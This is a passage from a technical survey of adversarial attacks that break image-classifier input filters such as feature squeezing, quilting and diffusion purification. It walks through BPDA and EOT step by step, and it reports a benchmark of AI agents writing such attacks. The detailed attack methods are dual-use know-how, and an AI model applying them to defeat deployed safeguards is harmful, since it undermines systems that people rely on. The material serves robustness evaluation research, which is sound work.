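An attacker can get past the detector without knowing about it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, reused the defenders' MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, squeezers and thresholds, and ran static attacks with stronger settings on 100 images from each dataset. They raised ε for iterated FGSM and, for Carlini–Wagner, raised κ, the lead that the false label must reach, above the 10 used in the defenders' tests.

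They also used the elastic-net attack, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues had introduced in *EAD* (2017). It adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

When β = 0, the elastic-net attack minimizes the ordinary Carlini–Wagner objective. After each gradient step, it resets every pixel change of β or less to zero and shrinks the others by β. If β = 0.01, a change of 0.008 disappears and a change of 0.050 becomes 0.040. Over many steps, this concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. In one MNIST test, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average ℓ1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6 but raised the ℓ∞ distance from 0.51 to 0.85.

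Sharma and Chen's untargeted results against the detector included:

| Dataset and attack | Success | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM | 100% | 81.2 | 1.83 | 0.070 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 32% | 10.5 | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 78% | 28.8 | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, κ = 70 | 100% | 120.2 | 2.83 | 0.243 |
| CIFAR-10, elastic-net, κ = 10 | 46% | 6.4 | 0.38 | 0.079 |
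| CIFAR-10, elastic-net, κ = 30 | 78% | 18.9 | 0.88 | 0.146 |
| MNIST, iterated FGSM | 100% | 196.0 | 10.17 | 0.900 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, κ = 20 | 15% | 27.2 | 2.47 | 0.665 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, κ = 40 | 87% | 42.0 | 3.59 | 0.831 |
| MNIST, elastic-net, κ = 20 | 80% | 15.3 | 2.77 | 0.921 |
| MNIST, elastic-net, κ = 40 | 97% | 26.5 | 3.80 | 0.972 |

On CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM beat the detector on every image at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.07, or about 18/255. That is more than twice the usual limit of 8/255, but Sharma and Chen judged the distortion minimal. Attackers who knew the defence could succeed with smaller changes. The adaptive attack by He and colleagues had needed an ℓ2 distance of only 0.60, although against a detector with different settings.

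On MNIST, iterated FGSM reached 100% success only at a perturbation size of 0.9, which is enough to turn a black pixel almost white. Sharma and Chen acknowledged that these digits were clearly distorted. The elastic-net attack did much better than Carlini–Wagner at κ = 20, probably because changes concentrated in fewer pixels are more likely to cross the 1-bit filter's cutoff. On CIFAR-10, its advantage in success rate had disappeared by κ = 30.

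Sharma and Chen also described the elastic-net digits as minimally distorted, even though the most altered pixels had changed almost completely. The defenders had objected to images with a lower average ℓ∞ distance. Both sides supported their judgements with sample pictures.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed 40 people MNIST digits altered so that people would see a different digit while most classifiers kept the old label. Changing about 26 pixels was enough in 55% of cases. The elastic-net attack's ℓ1 distance of 26.5 at κ = 40 is equivalent to turning about 26 pixels from black to white. The attack's changes may not form a new digit, but a perturbation of that size can, so the distance alone cannot establish that the original label is still right and the classifier is wrong.

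Even the defenders' perturbation limit of 0.3 allows changes that alter the digit people see, as happened in 21% of Jacobsen and colleagues' cases.

### Why digits and photographs differ

Results on MNIST mostly favor the defense, because the images are already nearly black and white. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can therefore push at most 6% of the pixels, about 47 out of 784, across the 0.5 cutoff. In the paper's test, an iterated attack with full knowledge of a classifier that takes 1-bit input caused an error rate of at most 11.4%.

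Colour reduction protects photographs far less. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked it with BPDA, using a smooth weighted average of the levels as the substitute for rounding. They tested ordinarily trained classifiers without the detector:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Levels | Clean accuracy, without and with the filter | Robust accuracy, without and with the filter |
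|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 | 99.2%, 98.8% | 0%, 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 2 | 91.2%, 77.2% | 0%, 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 95.0%, 83.7% | 4.2%, 9.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 8 | 94.5%, 88.1% | 27.5%, 30.8% |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, which have more intermediate greys than the digits. In CIFAR-10, the colour values are spread across the whole range. If they were spread evenly, with 8 levels about 11% would lie within 2 steps of a rounding boundary, and the filter would turn each push across a boundary into a jump of 36 steps. Using fewer levels leaves fewer boundaries but degrades the picture, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 38.3% with 2 levels. Choosing the colours to suit the dataset also helped little, as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still below 9% with 300 chosen colours.

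The MNIST figures also suggest that the defenders' 1% is too low. An attacker must normally fool the 1-bit copy to pass the detector, and the BPDA attack fooled it on about a quarter of images within the 0.3 limit. Passing the detector as well is harder, so the true rate for a well-designed attack could be anywhere from 1% to about 25%, or higher if a better attack exists.

Chen and colleagues could prove robustness for many images at smaller budgets. They listed every level each pixel could reach within the budget, then ran the classifier on every combination. If the label was always correct, no attack within that budget could succeed. This proved robustness for 96.4% of MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1 and 69.0% at 0.15. At 0.3 the figure was only 4.3%, mainly because most images had too many combinations to check.

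The protection that 1-bit input gives on MNIST depends on the perturbation limit and the kind of change allowed. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did better than a model with 1-bit input at a limit of 0.3, but worse at 0.35. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes a simple way around the ℓ∞ limit, which is to rotate the digits by 20° before an iterated attack. This reduced the 1-bit classifier's accuracy to 65%, and randomly flipping five pixels as well reduced it to below 50%. Without the attack, the classifier mislabelled fewer than 5% of the rotated digits.

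The CIFAR-10 results support the attackers. On that dataset, He and colleagues beat the combination of squeezers on every image with an average change of fewer than 3 steps per value, and static attacks beat the defenders' own version with larger changes that were still hard to see. The defenders' objection about unrecognisable images is therefore weak for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues tested the detector only against static attacks, but colour reduction alone added only 3.3 percentage points of robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255.

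## Total variation, image quilting and trained denoisers

JPEG compression, smoothing and colour reduction are normally deterministic, so an attacker who knows the procedure can account for it. Guo and colleagues argued that a strong input filter should be random and have no usable gradient. They adapted two image-processing methods with these properties, total variation minimisation and image quilting. Both worked well against static attacks, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then used BPDA and EOT to reduce the accuracy of classifiers protected by either filter to zero.

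### Total variation minimisation

This filter discards a random half of an image's colour values and rebuilds the picture from the rest. For each value it draws a number X, which is 1 (keep) or 0 (discard) with equal probability. It then finds the image z that minimises

‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication value by value, so the first term measures how far z departs from the values that were kept. The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns in each colour channel k:

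TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ]

Guo and colleagues set λ, the weight on smoothness, to 0.03. For a single row of grey pixels, the total variation is the sum of the steps between neighbours:

| Row of pixels | Steps between neighbours | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 200, 200 | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 100 |
| The same row with changes of ±4: 104, 96, 104, 204, 196 | 8, 8, 100, 8 | 124 |

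Flattening the small ripple lowers the total from 124 to 100. Blurring the edge into a ramp would not lower it further, because the values would still rise by 100 across the row. The filter therefore tends to remove ripples and keep edges. A perturbation that raises the whole row by 4 does not change the total variation, so removing it would not lower the total.

### Image quilting

Image quilting rebuilds the input from pieces of other photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5×5 pixels from ImageNet's training images. For each position on a grid, the filter finds the K patches that most resemble the corresponding part of the input and picks one of them at random. Neighbouring patches overlap, and the filter joins them along the line where the seam shows least. The first tests used K = 1, which made the choice of patch non-random, and later tests used K = 10.

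Every pixel in the output comes from a clean photograph, but the attacker can still influence which patches the filter uses. If part of the image is almost equally close to two database patches, a tiny change can switch which one the filter uses, much as it can push a colour value across a rounding boundary.

### Accuracy against static attacks

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and plotted accuracy against the normalised ℓ2 dissimilarity, ‖x′ − x‖₂/‖x‖₂. In one of their examples, iterated FGSM with ε = 0.03 (about 8/255) gave a dissimilarity of 0.075. They made larger Carlini–Wagner perturbations by computing one with κ = 0 and multiplying it by a constant, which increases its size without improving its direction.

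ResNet-50 classified 76% of clean images correctly, and without a filter the attacks nearly always succeeded. With total variation or quilting applied first, the network classified 30–40% of attacked images correctly. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops did better, at 40–60%. With quilting, accuracy hardly fell as the perturbation grew, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

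ResNet-50 was trained on random crops but not on the other filters' output, which may explain part of the crops' advantage. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on filtered images and tested them on the same attacked images. With these networks, quilting resisted 80–90% of the attacks, even at dissimilarities near 0.08.

That test changed two things at once. The new network was used to quilted pictures, but the attacker had also computed the perturbations on a different network. In a further experiment, the attacker had the retrained network and was unaware only of the filter. These are the accuracies at a dissimilarity of 0.06:

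| Attack | Quilting, attack computed on the ordinary network | Quilting, attack computed on the retrained network | Total variation, retrained network | Crops, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 39.6% | 31.4% | 49.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 65.6% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% | 44.7% | 44.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.1% | 30.5% | 48.4% | 41.1% |

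Access to the retrained network cost quilting 26 to 34 percentage points, before any attacker had tried to account for the quilting itself.

### BPDA, step by step

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss through a filter g and a classifier f is

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

J(x) contains the filter's slopes, which measure how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly. These slopes are zero for a filter that rounds, as JPEG does, so the whole gradient is zero however strongly the classifier reacts to its input.

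Athalye and colleagues kept the real filter for computing u but replaced J(x) with the slopes of a smooth function that resembles the filter. Most filters change an image little, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose output equals its input. The gradient then becomes ∇ᵤL(f(u), y). The attacker filters the current image, computes this gradient at the filtered version, and uses it to update the unfiltered one.

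Suppose an image has two values, 52 and 48, and a filter rounds each to the nearest multiple of 10. The classifier subtracts the second value from the first and answers "dog" if the result is above 5 and "cat" otherwise. The true label is "cat". The real gradient of this score is (0, 0), but with the identity substitute it is (1, −1), so the attack raises the first value and lowers the second. With a step size of 2:

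| Step | Image | After rounding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52, 48 | 50, 50 | 0 | Cat |
| 1 | 54, 46 | 50, 50 | 0 | Cat |
| 2 | 56, 44 | 60, 40 | 20 | Dog |

At a budget of 2, the filter stops every attack because neither value can reach a rounding boundary. At a budget of 4, it gives no protection, but ordinary PGD would still fail because the gradient is zero. An experimenter who relied on PGD would therefore measure perfect robustness at both budgets.

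BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it often needs more steps than an attack with true gradients. It uses the substitute only on the backward pass and runs the real filter on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. The identity is a poor substitute for some filters, including diffusion models, which rebuild the image over many steps and so respond to a change in the input in ways the identity does not capture.

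### EOT, step by step

With a random filter, the attacker doesn't know which version t of the filter the image will meet. EOT therefore aims to raise the average loss over all versions. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m random draws:

∇ₓE[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

Suppose the gradient for one colour value is +3 on 60% of draws and −2 on the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = +1, so the attacker should raise the value. A single draw gives the wrong direction 40% of the time, but the average of 30 draws is wrong only about 1% of the time.

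An attacker can easily combine the two methods against total variation minimisation. The attacker randomly chooses which values to discard, runs the real solver and computes the classifier's gradient at the result, treating the solver as the identity. The attacker repeats this with new random choices, averages the gradients and takes one step.

### The attacks on Guo and colleagues' filters

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random crops, BPDA against JPEG and colour reduction, and both against total variation and quilting. They attacked an Inception v3 classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random target label for each. Even against the strongest filter, the attack produced the target label every time and reduced accuracy to 0%.

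It did so at a normalised dissimilarity of 0.01, the smallest Guo and colleagues considered and a sixth of the size in the table above. The paper's results table gives the root-mean-square change as 0.005, or about 1.3 colour steps per value. The text gives 0.05, which is impossible at this dissimilarity. Colour values never exceed 1, so the root-mean-square change can be at most 0.01. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't fully know the quilting process.

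Another defence from the same conference resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers tested it with an attack over a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the fixed set weakened the attack because the perturbation adapted only to those patterns. Using EOT, they reduced accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (8/255), even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

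Athalye and colleagues also attacked two early purifiers, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image that a generative model considers more probable. It had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which BPDA reduced to 9%. Defense-GAN replaces an image of a digit with the closest image its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the filter would leave unchanged. The real filter's search was imperfect and altered them, so this attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

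### Pixel deflection and the guided denoiser

Two more filters appeared at a computer vision conference later in 2018. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. The high-level representation guided denoiser is a neural network trained to clean attacked images. It is the competition winner that Sharma and colleagues bypassed with low-frequency perturbations.

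Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked pixel deflection and the denoiser on ImageNet using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, smaller than the budgets in the original papers. Accuracy fell to 0% with either defense. Targeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the denoiser and 97% of the time against pixel deflection, where an attack counted as successful only if the target label appeared in nine out of ten tries.

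Attacking pixel deflection required BPDA, but attacking the denoiser required only PGD. The denoiser is a differentiable network without randomness, so an attacker can treat it as extra layers of the classifier. Its designers called their tests "white-box", but they assumed an attacker who knows about the classifier and not the denoiser.

### Using perturbation size to expose gradient masking

These defences had all seemed robust because the attacks were failing for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that can reveal this, several of which need only a range of perturbation budgets:

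| Check | What follows if it fails | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rises with ε | The attack is missing perturbations that a smaller budget already allowed | Weak attacks also gain from larger budgets |
| Success reaches 100% when ε is unlimited | The attack cannot find images that certainly exist | The attack may still be poor at small budgets |
| Accuracy is no better than guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 | The attack has missed even a plain grey picture | The same |
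| Minimum distances are below the distance to a real image of another class | Swapping in the other image would be a smaller change than the attack found | The true minimum may be far smaller |

An attack that succeeds less often at a larger budget is flawed, but this doesn't prove that the filter masks gradients. In Aydemir and colleagues' FGSM tests, accuracy rose slightly with the budget even without a filter, probably because a single long step overshoots. A static attack can also succeed less often at a larger budget because a filter happens to round its changes back to the original values.

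Some results that look reasonable fail the distance check. Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. In Sharma and Chen's tests of feature squeezing, iterated FGSM succeeded on every digit at an average distance of 10.17. For a typical digit, an attacker could have made a smaller change by replacing it with the nearest image of a different digit.

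Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged at any perturbation budget. If accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, the attack is not finding the worst case.

Other checks compare different attacks at the same perturbation size. An iterated attack should beat a single step, and an attacker with full knowledge should beat one who transfers images from another model. The second comparison revealed a problem with thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at 8/255 against their own attack with full knowledge. Images transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, even though that attack used less knowledge of the defence. BPDA reduced it to 30%, below what adversarial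 training achieved without the encoding.

PGD can also be compared with random search. If one of 100,000 random perturbations within the budget works and PGD has found none, PGD is failing. A random search that finds nothing means little, since random noise rarely fools a classifier even when adversarial images exist. For randomized filters, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness stopped it, probably a mistake in the attack.

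Carlini and colleagues warn that passing every check is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a defence works, and they expect some useless defences to pass them all. A failed check can discredit a robustness figure, but the only reason to believe one is that serious efforts to find better attacks have failed.

### Why randomness stops helping

EOT multiplies the cost of an attack by the number of draws, which might seem to give random filters a lasting advantage. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated several of the published attacks with only one draw per step. They took smaller steps or more of them in most cases:

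| Random defence | With EOT: gradients per image, success | Without EOT: gradients per image, success |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' filters | 30,000, 100% | 1,000, 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000, 100% | 200, 100% |

An iterated attack draws new randomness at every step, so it averages the gradients over many small steps even without EOT. EOT helped only when the randomness was much stronger. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on the 0–1 colour scale, an attack using 1,000 gradients had a targeted success rate of 40.3% when it averaged ten draws per step and 34.8% when it used one.

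Strong randomness also causes the classifier to make errors on clean images, so defenders retrain it on filtered images until it gives the right answer for any transformation the filter draws. Gao and colleagues call this invariance. If the classifier F is perfectly invariant, F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every random transformation t. The filter then has no effect on the output, and an attack that works on the classifier alone also works on the whole system.

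They illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem. The label y is +1 or −1, the input x is y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier returns the sign of x. The defence adds a random shift θ with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining randomness. For σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by ε = 0.5, their formulas give:

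| System | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the filter is added and falls again as the model regains invariance. Over all inputs, the random shift never helps. It lowers accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%. The share that survives the attack rises only because the filter already makes the model wrong on many of the inputs where the attack would have changed the answer.

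The proof covers only this simple setting, but experiments on photographs followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that chains randomly chosen transformations, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using up to six transformations and a perturbation size of 8/255. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With added Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked before retraining but were much more effective afterwards.

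Guo and colleagues' retraining improved accuracy against perturbations made for another network, but it also trained the new network to classify filtered images correctly, which should make an adaptive attack easier.

Random filters can still hinder an attacker who has few queries and doesn't know the transformations, because noise makes the model's answers less informative. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, found no evidence that such filters work against an attacker with full knowledge. They suggest using randomness to choose between independent ways of solving the task, such as different types of input, so that a single perturbation would have to defeat all of them. After breaking individual defences, Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded that randomness rarely helps unless it has a clear purpose in the design.

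### DRIFT and MAPE

The filter defence *DRIFT* sends each image through one of four small neural filters, chosen at random. Training keeps the predictions on clean images stable while pushing the filters' gradients in different directions, so that a perturbation made for one filter should not work on the others. It does this by penalising the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles.

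The paper's static PGD results, which it calls an upper bound, are for ViT-B/16, a transformer-based ImageNet classifier. The table compares them with results for EOT using different numbers of draws:

| ℓ∞ budget | Static PGD | EOT, 5 draws | EOT, 10 draws | EOT, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

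Accuracy under static PGD falls steadily as the budget grows, so it passes the first check above, but at 8/255 it is almost four times the accuracy under EOT with 20 draws. Static PGD needs a budget of more than 20/255 to fool the system on half the images, while EOT with 20 draws needs about 3/255.

The static test also does not distinguish a good version of the defence from a bad one. Without the training that separates the gradients, accuracy at 4/255 was 76.1% under static PGD, slightly higher than with the full defence. Under the adaptive attack, it was 8.5%, compared with 56.7% for the full defence.

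Even the accuracies reported under adaptive attack are probably too high. The main comparison with other defences used five draws, and accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 draws. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, the attacker doesn't need to sample, because four passes give the exact average over the four filters. Adding BPDA to EOT weakened the attack, raising accuracy on ViT-B/16 from 56.7% to 64.2%. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA's identity substitute replaced correct gradients with rougher ones.

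Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, trained a denoiser specifically against transfer attacks. Its training images were attacked through ten types of classifier, at budgets between 4/255 and 12/255. A scheduling rule favours classifiers that differ from the last one used and have been used less often, so that the denoiser is trained on a wide range of perturbations.

The table shows results on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The attack was iterated FGSM at 8/255, in the middle of the training range. The protected classifier was ResNet-34, so the first attack column is a static attack and the other two are transfers from different classifiers:

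| Filter | No attack | Attack from ResNet-34 | From ShuffleNet | From a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.03% | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Total variation | 66.2% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| Pixel deflection | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| Guided denoiser | 72.4% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 62.3% |
| MAPE | 74.9% | 71.5% | 70.3% | 65.4% |

MAPE was designed to withstand attacks that came from an unfamiliar classifier, and it lost less accuracy to them than the guided denoiser did. The older filters' scores show that such tests are a poor guide to performance against other attackers. Pixel deflection and the guided denoiser kept 67.3% and 69.7% accuracy in these tests under a static attack at 8/255, but adaptive attacks had already reduced both to 0% at 4/255. The comparison is not exact, because Liu and colleagues used smaller images and combined the older filters with adversarial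 training.

With total variation as the filter, the classifier was slightly more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. MAPE's accuracy also rose, from 74.9% on clean images to 75.3% on FGSM images made with another classifier. The perturbations were computed from the true labels, and a denoiser trained on similar images may have learned to detect traces of the label in the perturbations. Whatever the cause, these attacks are much weaker than the strongest possible at 8/255.

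### AI agents that build the attacks

Adaptive attacks take expert work, and few defences are tested with them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Much of this work is programming. In the study that introduced BPDA, rebuilding the nine defences took five times as long as attacking them.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences unaided. An AI agent receives the code of a published defence and must produce adversarial images that defeat it. The benchmark also includes simplified defences, written like homework exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences. Another, with a stronger language model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

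The gap suggests that agents struggled more with research code than with the principles of the attacks. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can break now, because coding agents have become much more capable since. Defenders can no longer count on a shortage of experts to keep a weak filter from being tested properly.

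## Diffusion purification

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, the early purifiers that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018, relied on older generative models. Diffusion models produce more realistic and varied images by removing noise step by step, which makes them an obvious choice for an input filter. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such filter, DiffPure. Other researchers have since attacked it at the same perturbation budgets, lowering its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 71% to 42%.

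### Adding noise and removing it

Developers train a diffusion model on pictures mixed with different amounts of random noise. A time t sets the amount: at 0 the picture is clean, and at 1 it is almost pure noise. DiffPure goes only as far as a chosen time t*. It first mixes the attacked image xₐ with Gaussian noise z:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · z, where α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Here β(s) is the rate at which noise enters. In the usual schedule it rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, so the integral is 0.1t + 9.95t².

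DiffPure then runs the process backwards from t* to 0:

dx = −½β(t) [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

The function s is a neural network's estimate of the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. Time runs backwards, so dt is negative and each step moves the picture in the direction s gives. The term dw adds a little fresh noise. At t* = 0.1, DiffPure takes 100 steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

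Diffusion models put colour values on a scale from −1 to 1. At t* = 0.1, α is about 0.896, so DiffPure multiplies the picture by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.322. Relative to the picture, that is about 43 colour steps out of 255, more than five times an 8/255 perturbation. If an attack raises a colour value from 100 to 108, the noisy value falls between 65 and 151 on about two thirds of draws. Without the attack, the range would be 57 to 143. The same calculation for other values of t* gives:

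| t* | Contrast kept | Noise (colour steps) | Where Nie and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 97% | 33 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 43 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
| 0.15 | 89% | 66 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 435 | Faces, 16/255 |

The noise is much larger than the perturbation in any single colour value, but not over a whole image, because the attacker coordinates all 3,072 values. A full 8/255 perturbation on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The noise spreads over every direction, and its typical size along the perturbation's direction is only 43/255, or 0.17, about a tenth of the perturbation's length. Making the two equal would take a t* of about 0.5, which leaves 28% of the picture's contrast. A perturbation with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is easier for the noise to mask, since it is about four times the noise at t* = 0.075.

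Nie and colleagues proved that noisy attacked images and noisy clean images become steadily harder to tell apart as t grows. The theorem does not establish how similar they are at a particular t*. At the settings DiffPure uses, much of a large perturbation remains when denoising begins.

To check their gradient calculations, Nie and colleagues worked through a simple case in which the data follow a normal distribution. Their formula also reveals which changes the denoising removes. If natural pictures vary along some pattern with variance v, the purifier passes on this share of any change to that pattern:

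αv / (1 − α + αv)

| Natural variance of the pattern | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.2 | t* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 2% | 0.7% |

The purifier nearly erases changes that would be unusual in a natural picture but keeps most of those that look like ordinary variation. An attacker who knows this can build the perturbation from patterns that look like ordinary variation. Real photographs do not follow a normal distribution, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

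### Choosing t*

If the attacker's budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, the defender must double the noise to keep the same ratio between the two, which means raising t* from 0.1 to about 0.19. As the top row of the table shows, more noise also erases the ordinary variation that distinguishes one object from another, so the reverse process may produce a realistic picture of the wrong object. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this purification error in *NADD*.

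Nie and colleagues reported clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 91.0% at t* = 0.075 and 89.0% at t* = 0.1. As t* increased, robust accuracy rose and then fell. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. This limit equals the length of the perturbation at t* = 0 and grows as t* increases, so it captures the damage done by the noise but not the benefit.

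Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied t* from 0.03 to 0.3 under a stronger attack at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell as t* increased, while robust accuracy peaked at a t* of about 0.2. In one configuration, robust accuracy was 44.8% at t* = 0.1 and 50.4% at t* = 0.2.

Purifying the image more than once has a similar effect. On ImageNet at 4/255, one pass at t* = 0.2 gave 64.8% clean accuracy and 19.8% robust accuracy. A second pass lowered clean accuracy to 59.1% and raised robust accuracy to 25.0%.

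A purifier trained on one kind of picture can add more noise without losing much accuracy on clean images. With a model trained only on faces, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.5, and a glasses classifier was still right on 93.8% of clean images. Clean accuracy fell more on the harder task of recognising a smile, from 89.8% at t* = 0.4 to 87.6% at 0.5.

DiffPure is also slow. At t* = 0.1, it took 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, 190 times as long as the classifier alone.

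### From 71% to 42%

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient through all 100 denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation and stores almost nothing. They combined it with EOT (20 draws) and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes APGD.

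Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% at 8/255 and 78.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, it was 40.9% at 4/255. A static attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 left accuracy at 89.6%, about the same as on clean images.

Lee and Kim suspected that the adjoint method gave inaccurate gradients, since its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They backpropagated directly through a shortened purifier that covered the same range of noise in 20 steps, and tested the attacked images on the full 100-step version. With PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy was 74.4% using adjoint gradients and 46.8% using gradients from the shortened purifier. The approximation had to be reasonably close, since gradients from a four-step purifier only reduced accuracy to 62.9%.

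The choice of attack mattered too. With gradients from the shortened purifier, AutoAttack left 63.6% accuracy, 17 points more than PGD with EOT.

The better gradients also reversed two earlier conclusions. The purifier GDMP steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input. Under BPDA, its robust accuracy had been about 75% with or without steering. Lee and Kim measured 38.4% without steering, 24.1% with the original steering, and 6.9% with steering that preserved the structure of the input. Steering raised clean accuracy, but under attack it kept the result close to the attacked image.

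Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. In Lee and Kim's test, one such classifier scored 69.0% alone, 58.2% behind a purifier at t* = 0.1, and 53.0% at t* = 0.2.

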